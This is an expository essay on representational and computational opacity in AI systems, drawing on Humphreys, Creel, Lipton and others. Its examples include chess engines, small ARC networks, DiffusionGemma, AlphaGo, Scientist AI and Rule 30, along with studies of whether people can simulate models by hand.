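# Representational and computational opacity in AI systems, and when opacity creates risk

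## What it means for an AI system to be opaque

An AI system is opaque to a person when that person cannot know what matters about how the system gets from its input to its output. The chess program Stockfish, for example, chooses a move by playing out possible moves and replies, then scoring the position at the end of each line. Anyone who knows the rules can examine one of those positions on a board. For years the score came from a formula that, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts had handcrafted out of chess concepts. *Chess AI* (2021) lists the position and activity of the pieces and the phase of the game among them. A programmer could explain a score by reading off the formula's terms. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could do the scoring instead. It starts from little more than the placement of the pieces, and its first layer, in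 a later version of Stockfish's source code, is 3,072 numbers wide. No chess concept is attached to any of those numbers, so a programmer cannot explain the network's score in the same way. The network is also much stronger. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the old formula about 250 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger player expects to score about four points out of five. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023.

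### Networks, models and agents

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes an early version of the unit, the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results, and returns one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it does not. A perceptron with two inputs, both multiplied by 1, and a threshold of 1.5 returns one only when both inputs are one, so it computes logical AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Anyone can understand a unit like this in isolation. Modern networks stack units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, explains that a network is "deep" when it has more than one hidden layer between input and output.

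The multipliers are the network's weights, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The chess networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) have up to 270 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one point while processing an input, so activations change with every new position or sentence.

Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Stockfish's network was trained on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but not the individual weights, so there is no designer to ask what a given weight is for.

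A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, which is working that the model writes out before its answer and reads back as part of its input. An AI agent is a system that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Today, most agents are built around a language model. An agent issues a command, receives the result and goes on to the next step, often without a person approving each step.

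### Humphreys's definition

The most common definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which discusses scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a given moment if X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it at that moment ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). It is essentially epistemically opaque, a stronger condition, if X could not possibly know all of those elements, given the kind of being X is. For example, a program is opaque in the weaker sense to a student who has not yet read its code, and in the stronger sense to every human if its workings exceed what any human mind can take in.

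Both forms of opacity depend on who is trying to understand a process as well as on the process itself. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof may treat a step as essential to the justification while another finds it trivial enough to omit. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, traces this relativity to two sources. Individuals differ in what they already know and what they want from a system, so they differ over which of its elements are relevant. Any population of knowers also has limits on the amount and complexity of information it can process, and these limits apply even to its best-informed member.

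One objection to the word "all" in the definition is that it makes almost every machine opaque to almost everyone. When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applied the idea to language models, a reader asked whether it also covered his refrigerator and his mountain bike, since he didn't know how they worked either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. This seems right, but opacity also depends on the agent's purpose. The owner of a refrigerator needs to know that it keeps milk cold, and can check with a thermometer. A technician needs to know which part has failed, and can test for that. Both can find out what they need to know. Müller ties the relevant purpose to justification. Someone whose application a bank has rejected wants to know the reasons for the decision, and a list of the physical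 causes inside the computer would not supply them.

Time also matters, though there is some disagreement about how. Schliesser's version of the definition requires that the responsible person be able to survey the steps in a timely manner, which neither users nor engineers of language models can do while the model is running. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs. The obstacle is size, because checking a sufficiently long program line by line could take longer than a human lifetime. Both points hold, for different purposes. An accident investigator can wait for the logs, but a process may be opaque to an operator who has ten seconds to stop an agent, even if a colleague could reconstruct it by the following week.

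Greif takes opacity to be "essential" to the extent that a knower has no realistic means of getting past certain real-world constraints. This is a more modest reading than the fixed barrier suggested by the phrase "given the nature of X". Humphreys's own article supports it, since it grants that new mathematical techniques could remove the opacity of some simulations. By contrast, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. Their grounds for opacity in principle include mathematics that nobody yet knows, layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify, and programs that rewrite themselves during operation. But the first two grounds reflect the current state of research, and a sufficiently complete log would address the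 third, so these grounds probably establish only a very high degree of opacity in practice.

Some evidence also suggests that better tools can make a network easier to understand without any change in human abilities. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without search. They call its individual neurons uninterpretable, but they used newer tools to split its computation into simpler features, some of which a chess player can name, such as one that becomes active on squares holding an opposing knight. This is a partial success on one network, and chess is unusually convenient to study because its rules allow exact checks.

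### Secrecy, lack of skill and what remains

The same system can be opaque to its user and clear to its engineer. Suppose a bank uses a simple table to decide credit card applications. The program adds points for income and for years at the same address, subtracts points for missed payments, and declines anyone below a cut-off. A rejected applicant receives a one-line letter and cannot tell whether the address or the missed payments made the difference, but the engineer who maintains the program can open the table and find out in a minute.

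The engineer's advantage may not last, either. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still rely on. Most curricula dropped COBOL decades ago, and the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring. Companies now lack people who can maintain the old code, so a bank's program can become opaque to the bank even if the code hasn't changed.

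The remedy in cases like these is fairly obvious, though not always easy. The table can be disclosed, or someone can be trained to read the code. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, on which much of the later literature builds, separates such cases from a harder one. Companies and governments may conceal how a system works, and people may lack the technical education to understand it. But machine learning also produces opacity through a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and, in a passage that Creel quotes, "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure and technical education do not remove this mismatch, because training adjusts millions of numbers together towards whatever combination lowers the error, and ordinarily nothing in the procedure favours combinations that a person could put into words.

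Müller draws a similar boundary with different labels. "Shallow" opacity affects only the people subject to a system, as when a bank could find the reasons for a refusal but does not give them. "Standard" or "black box" opacity also affects experts, and limits what they can find out even after research. Müller adds "deep" opacity, which no expert could remove even with the best efforts. The argument for this third kind concerns data. An institution may release a dataset it believes is anonymous, but nobody can guarantee that a future method, or a combination with another dataset, will not identify the people in it. The term "standard" opacity, not "deep", best fits a neural network whose own developers cannot explain its output.

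Mann and colleagues propose a short sequence of questions for telling these cases apart. The first is whether someone is deliberately withholding access. If not, the next is whether the relevant experts understand the system. If they do, laypeople probably lack the skills, knowledge or tools to understand it. If they do not, possible causes include the system's complexity, a form of representation foreign to humans, and each expert's reliance on colleagues whose work they cannot assess.

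When a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone with sufficient hardware can download the model, inspect every weight and record every activation for any input. The developer may still keep the training data secret. Even with this access, specialists cannot, in general, explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Representational opacity and computational opacity are two forms of opacity that can remain even for a skilled person who has full access to the model.

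### Algorithm, code and run

Even someone with full access to an AI system may lack several kinds of knowledge about it. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. She distinguishes three forms of transparency and treats opacity as the absence of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Scientists assemble them from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and when these do not fit together, programmers add local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in climate theory. After years of such fixes, the model may still appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though the fixes have changed what it computes.

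Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though they knew which calculation they wanted the software to perform.

Run transparency is knowledge of one execution of a program, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays that strike a balloon-borne telescope can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt its measurements. The algorithm and the code may be faultless, and finding the error would require knowing the machine's state during that flight.

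Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. This puts her at odds with Humphreys, whose earlier work treated a process as transparent once someone could break it into acceptable steps. Creel objects that a programmer can always trace the path a program takes, but may learn very little by doing so. The one path that is easy to follow might end immediately in an error message. And a person who had checked every step separately might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result.

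Given the weights and an image, a patient person could calculate the response of every neuron in a small neural network and predict how it will classify the image. That person would still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel argues that neural networks lack functional transparency because we know the algorithm that did the learning but not how the learned "algorithm" produces its result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that philosophers still debate which features of deep networks are sufficient to make them opaque, and in which sense.

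Creel's scheme helps locate the difficulty in understanding a language model. Engineers understand the code that multiplies the weights and activations, and they can pin down a single run quite well by saving the input, the version of the weights and the random choices. Developers can also store every activation if the storage is worth the cost, so recording is not the main obstacle, though Schliesser complains that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators can use a flight recorder because they know that one channel gives the altitude and another the speed of an engine, but activations come with no such key. According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys later gave the opacity of deep networks its own name, "representational opacity".

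## How representational and computational opacity differ

A single run of an AI system can be described as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the input, sₙ is the output, and a step of computation leads from each state to the next. The system is representationally opaque to a person who cannot read the intermediate states as statements, quantities or concepts they understand. It is computationally opaque to a person who cannot follow or reconstruct the process that links the states, whether or not they can read the states themselves. Both kinds of opacity, like opacity in general, depend on who the person is, what they want to find out and how long they have.

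A state counts as readable if a person can describe its content correctly. Correctness matters because people can attach a plausible label to almost any pattern of numbers.

Anyone analyzing a system also has to decide what counts as a state. They could divide a chess program's run into board positions, or into the contents of the processor's registers after every clock cycle. A chess player can read the positions but not the register contents, although both describe the same run. Calling a system opaque in either way therefore makes little sense without specifying the level of description.

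### One system of each kind

A system can have either kind of opacity without the other. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | A person can follow the steps | A person cannot follow the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read the states | Short decision tree | Chess search engine with a handcrafted scoring formula |
| A person cannot read the states | Small network with unlabelled internal features | Large neural network |

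A decision tree is a set of nested questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a point in a tree that represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. If the tree has only three or four such questions, a doctor can say which group the patient belongs to at each point and reach the tree's conclusion by hand in seconds.

Before August 2020, the chess engine Stockfish was computationally opaque but not representationally opaque. People could read its positions and scoring formula, but it examined millions of positions a second, so nobody could follow how all of them together led to the chosen move.

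The small network needs more explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest member handles sequences of two numbers, so it simply has to find the smaller one, and it does so with two internal neurons and ten parameters. ARC also built a version by hand with round weights, which makes the arithmetic easy to trace. Call the values of the two neurons *a* and *b*, both zero at the start. When a number *x* arrives, the network updates them as follows:

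- new *a* = max(0, *b* − *a* + *x*)
- new *b* = max(0, *a* − *b* − *x*)

At the end, the network scores the first position *a* − *b* and the second *b* − *a*, and picks the one with the higher score. Suppose the input is 5 and then 3. The neurons hold 5 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which is correct. A reader can check these operations in a minute, but the neurons have no labels, and nothing about the pair (0, 2) indicates what it stands for.

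A large neural network, such as a language model with billions of weights, is opaque in both ways. Its activations have no labels, and it performs far too many operations for anyone to work through.

The type of model does not determine which cell a system belongs in. Lipton points out that deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models people usually regard as interpretable, limits the depth of its standard decision trees so a person can still work through them. Both kinds of opacity come in degrees, and the four systems in the table are fairly clear cases.

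### Related distinctions

The closest published match to this distinction is in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* by Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). DiffusionGemma is a language model that starts with random tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly revises all of them until the text settles, rather than writing the text in order. The paper divides transparency into two parts. Variable transparency is whether people understand snapshots of the model's state during the computation, and algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output. Representational opacity is a lack of variable transparency, and computational opacity is roughly a lack of algorithmic transparency.

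Readable snapshots of DiffusionGemma's text may not show how it reached an answer. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth revision, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three revisions, it filled in the reasoning further down the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. A reader can understand the words in each snapshot, but any token may have influenced any other, including those earlier in the text, so the order of the text does not show the order of the reasoning.

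The match is imperfect because the definition of computational opacity used here deliberately leaves out readability, while Engels and colleagues define algorithmic transparency by what people can do with the snapshots. Their definition suits a model like DiffusionGemma, whose snapshots they found largely readable. It is less clear how to apply it to the ten-parameter network, whose steps are easy to follow but whose snapshots mean nothing to the reader.

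Lipton's older terms are decomposability and simulatability. A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A model that is not decomposable will often be representationally opaque, and one that is not simulatable will often be computationally opaque. But decomposability covers the fixed parts of a model as well as its changing states, so a model with anonymous input columns is not decomposable, regardless of what it computes.

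Simulatability also conflates a model's total size with the amount of computation behind one prediction, although Lipton himself separates them. A balanced decision tree for diagnosis with about a million endpoints needs only twenty yes-or-no answers about each patient, because twenty answers are enough to distinguish a million cases. A doctor could easily follow one diagnosis but could never survey the whole tree. The tree is therefore computationally opaque to an auditor who wants to know how it treats patients in general, but not to a patient who wants to know how it reached one result.

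*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that adopts Lipton's terms, treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. The small-network cell of the table would then be empty. The nesting seems mistaken, since a person can simulate the ten-parameter network without being able to explain what its parts stand for.

The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has at least three meanings. Lipton applies it to the training procedure, for example to whether one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites Lipton but applies the phrase to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A network with published weights might well be transparent in that sense, but Engels and colleagues would not call it algorithmically transparent unless people could also reconstruct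 how it reached its outputs.

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish three main forms of opacity. Access opacity arises when secrecy, lack of skill or complexity prevents people from locating the relevant elements of a system or working out their role. Link opacity arises when scientists use a system to model a phenomenon but learn too little from the system about the phenomenon's causes, mechanisms or laws. Semantic opacity arises when people cannot give meaning to the information in a system because of the format in which the system stores and manipulates it.

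Semantic opacity has two branches, which closely match the pair in the table. Content opacity is the same as representational opacity and concerns the stored information. A rule-based system stores strings of symbols that stand for things in the world, whereas the parameters of a deep network are the values that minimise its prediction error. A system is inferentially opaque when the format of its inferences keeps people from making sense of its reasoning. Inferential opacity is narrower than computational opacity because it concerns what the steps mean, not how many there are. A chess engine is not inferentially opaque, because each step of its search makes sense. The search is hard to follow because of its size, which Facchini and Termine place under access opacity.

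Link opacity is distinct from both representational and computational opacity. For example, a molecular biologist may want to know how mutations cause a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease may be easy to read and to follow, but the biologist may still learn nothing from it about the mechanism.

The philosopher of science Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between how a deep network learns and what it has learned. The "how" is the way training changes the network in response to data, so it concerns the system's history rather than any one run. The "what" consists of the features of the data that the network relies on, and it overlaps with representational opacity because those features usually have no names. Boge's evidence that one can be understood without the other includes an experiment in particle physics. Physicists removed information about one physical quantity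 at a time from a network's data and tested whether the network could still tell signal from background. In one version of the task, removing just the information about a particle's mass destroyed the network's performance. The physicists thus learned something about what the network used without studying how training had changed its weights or reading any activations.

### Two mixed cases

Many systems combine parts that belong in different cells. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searches through board positions, as a chess engine does. At each position it has already searched, it scores moves by their results so far, plus a bonus that is larger for moves that one neural network rates as likely and that the search has tried less often. It then follows the move with the highest score. When it reaches a new position, a second network estimates the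 chance of winning from there. AlphaGo averages this estimate with the result of a quick simulated game and uses the average to update the scores of the moves that led there. After many thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Every state in AlphaGo's search is readable. A Go player can look at any position and see the estimated chance of winning from it. The player cannot find out why the estimate is 0.6 and not 0.4, because the reasons lie in the network's activations (researchers have since extracted some concepts from AlphaZero, a successor). The search is computationally opaque because it contains so many positions, and each evaluation is both representationally and computationally opaque.

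This affects how much an explanation from such a system is worth. AlphaGo could display the line of play it predicts, and a player might find it convincing. But the program would have chosen that line because the network scored it highly. Lipton would class the displayed line as a post-hoc explanation, which may convey useful information without showing how the model works.

"Scientist AI" combines the two kinds of opacity differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes it as a safer alternative to AI agents. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. A system trained to imitate text learns what people would say, which may be false. Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability that a statement is true, including statements about causes that nobody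 has observed directly.

The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, by Bengio, describes making the unobserved causes readable by expressing them in natural language. The target of training is then the probability of a statement Y, given a context X and all the data D, written P(Y | X, D). Calculating this exactly is infeasible for any realistic body of data, so a neural network approximates it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, adds that the training data would separate factual statements from acts of communication. "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" would appear in a special factual syntax, which the system would also use for hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

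A person could then read the system's statements and the probability it assigns to each, but could not follow how the network got from the evidence to a probability such as 0.9. In AlphaGo, the program moves between positions by the rules of Go and the networks supply numbers along the way, whereas in Scientist AI the network itself computes the conclusion from the evidence.

Auditors can still run some checks. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one, so an auditor could ask the system for both and check the sum. A failure would reveal an error, but a system could pass every such test and still be wrong about the world. The readable statements may also omit something that influences the answer, since the network could carry information in its activations that no statement expresses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced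 a mathematical framework for building a predictor that is honest and has no goals of its own. If a real trained network were guaranteed to have these properties, users would have less need to follow its inference.

### Can a person read a state without following the computation?

One might doubt that the two kinds of opacity are separate. If the meaning of a state lies in how later steps use it, nobody could read a system's states without following its computation, and representational opacity would only be a consequence of computational opacity.

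Two examples support this view. In ARC's handmade version of the ten-parameter network, a little algebra shows that, for inputs *x* and *y*, the neurons hold max(0, *y* − *x*) and max(0, *x* − *y*). The 2 in the example therefore means that the first number was larger by 2, which no one could have discovered from the 2 alone. ARC's researchers used a similar method to label neurons in a 432-parameter network. By following the strong connections, they found that one neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if that is larger), while another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum.

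A state that looks readable may still be misread. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs the model wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw the 3 in an early snapshot might have taken it for a mistake. Lipton makes a similar point about linear models, in which each weight supposedly gives the strength of an association. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

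The objection is limited, because a label established by tracing the computation can be reused. A person who knows that a neuron holds the running maximum can read that value in the next run without tracing the computation again, just as people read thermometers without thinking about the expansion of mercury. Labelling a state also does not require understanding the whole system. ARC worked out approximately what five of the sixteen neurons in the 432-parameter network compute, but still thinks it has failed to understand the network fully.

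Researchers can also follow a computation without knowing what its states represent. The trained version of the ten-parameter network gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained this error rate without saying what either neuron stands for. It divided the possible pairs of inputs into six regions, showed that the network's output follows a simple linear formula in each, and calculated how often the formulas would give the wrong answer. The estimate came very close to the measured rate.

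The two kinds of opacity are distinct, but in trained networks reducing one often depends on reducing the other. This also explains why it is hard to find convincing examples of small networks that can be traced but not labeled. A network small enough to trace is often small enough to label with a little more effort. Of the networks in the collection, the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

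### Does transparency depend on purpose alone?

Greif raises a different objection, arguing that the transparency of an AI model depends primarily on the purpose of the modelling, not on the model's computational properties. Greif reasons that because computers are universal machines, the same program can model many different things, so the algorithm alone does not determine what its elements represent. Physicists have used Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a result from many random samples, to study nuclear explosions, and statisticians have used them to draw inferences from data. A person could understand the method perfectly without knowing anything about either subject.

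Greif contrasts this with the MONIAC, a machine that the economist Bill Phillips built around 1949, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represented money flowing through an economy. Phillips chose the parts so that an observer could see what they represented. Making an algorithm easier to follow, by contrast, may not help a scientist understand what it is supposed to model. Similarly, Facchini and Termine report that researchers who study human vision sometimes regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network is somewhat closer to the brain and can suggest how a brain might carry out the task.

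Greif is right that no system is transparent or opaque in itself, and both definitions allow for this by including a purpose. But once the purpose is fixed, computational properties make a large difference. A player who wants to know why an engine rejected a certain move can easily find out if the engine examined five positions, but not if it examined fifty million, even though the player and the purpose are the same. Greif grants that making algorithms tractable may often be necessary for understanding a model, and denies only that it is sufficient.

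The objection is also mainly about scientific models, which are supposed to represent something in the world. A program that approves loans or deletes files on a server need not represent anything. The people affected want to know what led to its outputs, and the elements relevant to that are usually inside the computation.

### Remedies and remaining checks

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of opacity may do nothing for the other. To reduce representational opacity, researchers can try to label the states a system already has, or developers can design the system so that information must pass through readable states, as in the Scientist AI proposal. Neither approach would help with a handcrafted chess engine, whose positions are already readable but whose search has too many steps to follow. The user needs fewer steps, a summary of the lines that mattered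 most, or a second program that checks the steps automatically. These measures do little for a large network whose activations have no labels. A program could search a log of the activations quickly, but the user still wouldn't know what the numbers represent.

The two kinds of opacity also allow different checks. When the states are readable but too numerous to follow, people can still examine individual ones. A strong player who doubts an engine's recommended line can look for a better reply, and finding one refutes the line. Failing to find one proves much less, because the engine may have made a mistake in a position the player never examined.

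When a system's states are unreadable but its steps are few, people can instead calculate how it will behave. ARC's estimate for the ten-parameter network needed only a handful of operations, whereas testing would have taken tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision. This works only for very small systems, because the number of regions to examine grows exponentially with the network's depth. For a large network that is opaque in both ways, people mostly have to rely on testing its outputs, and ordinary tests directly cover only the inputs tried.

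## Computation that is hard to follow although every state is readable

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Like Stockfish before 2020, it used a handcrafted scoring formula, so a strong player could make sense of any one position and its score. But in three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, which would take a person more than 1,100 years to read at one per second without a break.

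A chess search is hard to follow only because it has so many steps. Its branches are mostly independent, so a team could divide them up, and a player who wants to know why Deep Blue rejected one move can ignore most of the others. Some readable formats may stay easier to understand than others as systems grow. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a system of 200 logical rules with a network of 200 linked probabilities. The rules may be easier to understand, but it is less clear that 100,000 rules would be easier than 100,000 probabilities, since a user can at least query the network for the probability of a given statement.

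### Late steps that depend on early ones

A much shorter computation can be hard to follow if each step depends on the one before. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example with two rules:

- If *x* is more than 30, then *y* = 3*x* + 4. Otherwise, *y* = *x*.
- If *y* is more than 15, then *z* = 4*y* + 3. Otherwise, *z* = *y*.

An input of 30 gives *y* = 30 and *z* = 123, while an input of 31 gives *y* = 97 and *z* = 391. With only two rules, a person can work out every case: *z* equals *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above 30. With fifty such rules, there may be too many cases to list, and a small difference in the input can change every later value.

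A complete log solves only part of this problem. If the computer has saved every intermediate value, fifty people can each check one rule and together confirm the result in a minute. But to find out what a different input would have produced, someone has to work through the rules in order from the first value that changes. Opaque serial depth would not measure this difficulty, because it counts only sequential computation that passes through no readable state.

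### Computation with no known shortcut

People can often skip a long computation because they know a formula for the result. For example, they can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the answer. For some computations, nobody knows a formula like this.

A standard example is Rule 30, one of 256 very simple programs that Stephen Wolfram began to study in the early 1980s. It is a cellular automaton, which means a row of cells that a fixed rule updates again and again, with each cell's new value depending only on nearby cells. As Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* explains, a new cell depends on the three cells above it: left, middle and right. If the middle or the right cell is 1, write down 1, and otherwise write down 0. The new cell is 1 if this number differs from the left cell, and 0 if it is the same. Starting from a single 1, with zeros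 everywhere else, the first rows are:

```
Row 0          1
Row 1        1 1 1
Row 2      1 1 0 0 1
Row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

For example, the three cells above the centre of row 2 are all 1. The middle and right cells give 1, which matches the left cell, so the new cell is 0. The three cells above the centre of row 3 are 1, 0 and 0. The middle and right cells give 0, which differs from the left cell, so the new cell is 1.

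A child could continue the Rule 30 pattern, and every row is readable, but working out the centre cell of row one million directly means filling in about half a trillion cells. The centre cell is much easier to find under Rule 90, a close relative in which a new cell is 1 when the left and right cells above it differ. The pattern that grows from a single 1 is symmetrical, so the cells on either side of the centre always match, and the centre is 0 in every row after the first. This argument doesn't work for Rule 30 because it treats left and right differently.

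Rule 30 may still have a shortcut that nobody has found. Wolfram has offered prizes for settling whether the centre column ever starts to repeat, how often each value occurs, and how much work it takes to find a given cell. All three questions were still open in September 2026, according to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026). That paper rules out some very simple shortcuts, showing that a machine that reads the row number one binary digit at a time, starting with the last, and then outputs the centre cell would need at least 8,191 internal states. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) excludes a column that settles permanently on one value, but not one that repeats a longer pattern.

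People can also know a lot about a system's average behaviour without being able to predict a single run. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses determine the first row, the centre cell of every later row is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The theorem does not apply to the pattern that starts from a single 1.

There is now a proof that a famous calculation, the permanent, has no shortcuts of a certain kind. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be formed by multiplying one number from each row, without using any column twice. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450. Each sum has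 only six products here, but a table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion. Quick methods can compute the determinant without listing them all. The fastest known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ operations for a table with *n* rows, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no quick method can compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that any such method needs at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is a positive constant. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* for any fixed *k*. Mathematicians write this result as VP ≠ VNP. The result doesn't rule out a quick method that works directly on the binary digits of the numbers,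 as ordinary computers can.

### Experiments on whether people can simulate a model

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and asked each of them to work through three models by hand. For each model, participants calculated the yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input. The models were a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability) and a very small neural network. For the last two, a form led participants through the arithmetic. The researchers analysed responses from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

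| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54 percent for neural networks after a change is not statistically distinguishable from the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, even though participants could see the calculations they had already completed. This fits the point about logs, since a change to the input can alter all the later values. But the network's intermediate numbers also had no meaningful labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much each kind of opacity contributed.

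Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. In one decision tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network, but accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees. The other two types of model covered narrower ranges of operation counts that did not overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that of model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the study included no other model of that size.

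Other experiments suggest that the operation count is an incomplete guide. Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used more than 2,100 responses to test whether explanations help people predict a model's output. For tabular data, people did better with LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simpler model. A method based on prototypical examples helped them predict the effect of changes to both text and tabular inputs. A person may be able to predict a model's output fairly well without reproducing its steps.

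Someone can trace a model's computation by filling in every box on a form correctly and still have no idea why the model works, as Creel argued about tracing programs. Slack and colleagues therefore treat their simulation tasks as a minimum requirement, so a model that people cannot simulate should not count as interpretable.

### The cost of answering questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues measured how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. For a given question, they treated one type of model as more interpretable than another if the question was easier to answer for the first type.

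One such question concerns the minimum change required. Given a model, an input made up of yes-or-no features, and a number *k*, is there another input that differs in at most *k* features and gets a different result? Suppose a bank uses this decision tree:

1. Is the applicant's income above the threshold? If yes, approve. If no, go to question 2.
2. Has the applicant missed a payment? If yes, decline. If no, go to question 3.
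3. Has the applicant lived at the same address for three years? If yes, approve. If no, decline.

The bank declines an applicant who has a low income, a missed payment and a new address. To find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, a computer can check each endpoint of the tree marked "approve" and count how many answers on the path to it differ from the applicant's. One of the two endpoints requires a single change, a higher income. The other requires two, no missed payment and a longer stay at the address, so the minimum is one. The work grows only modestly with the size of the tree, because the computer visits each endpoint once.

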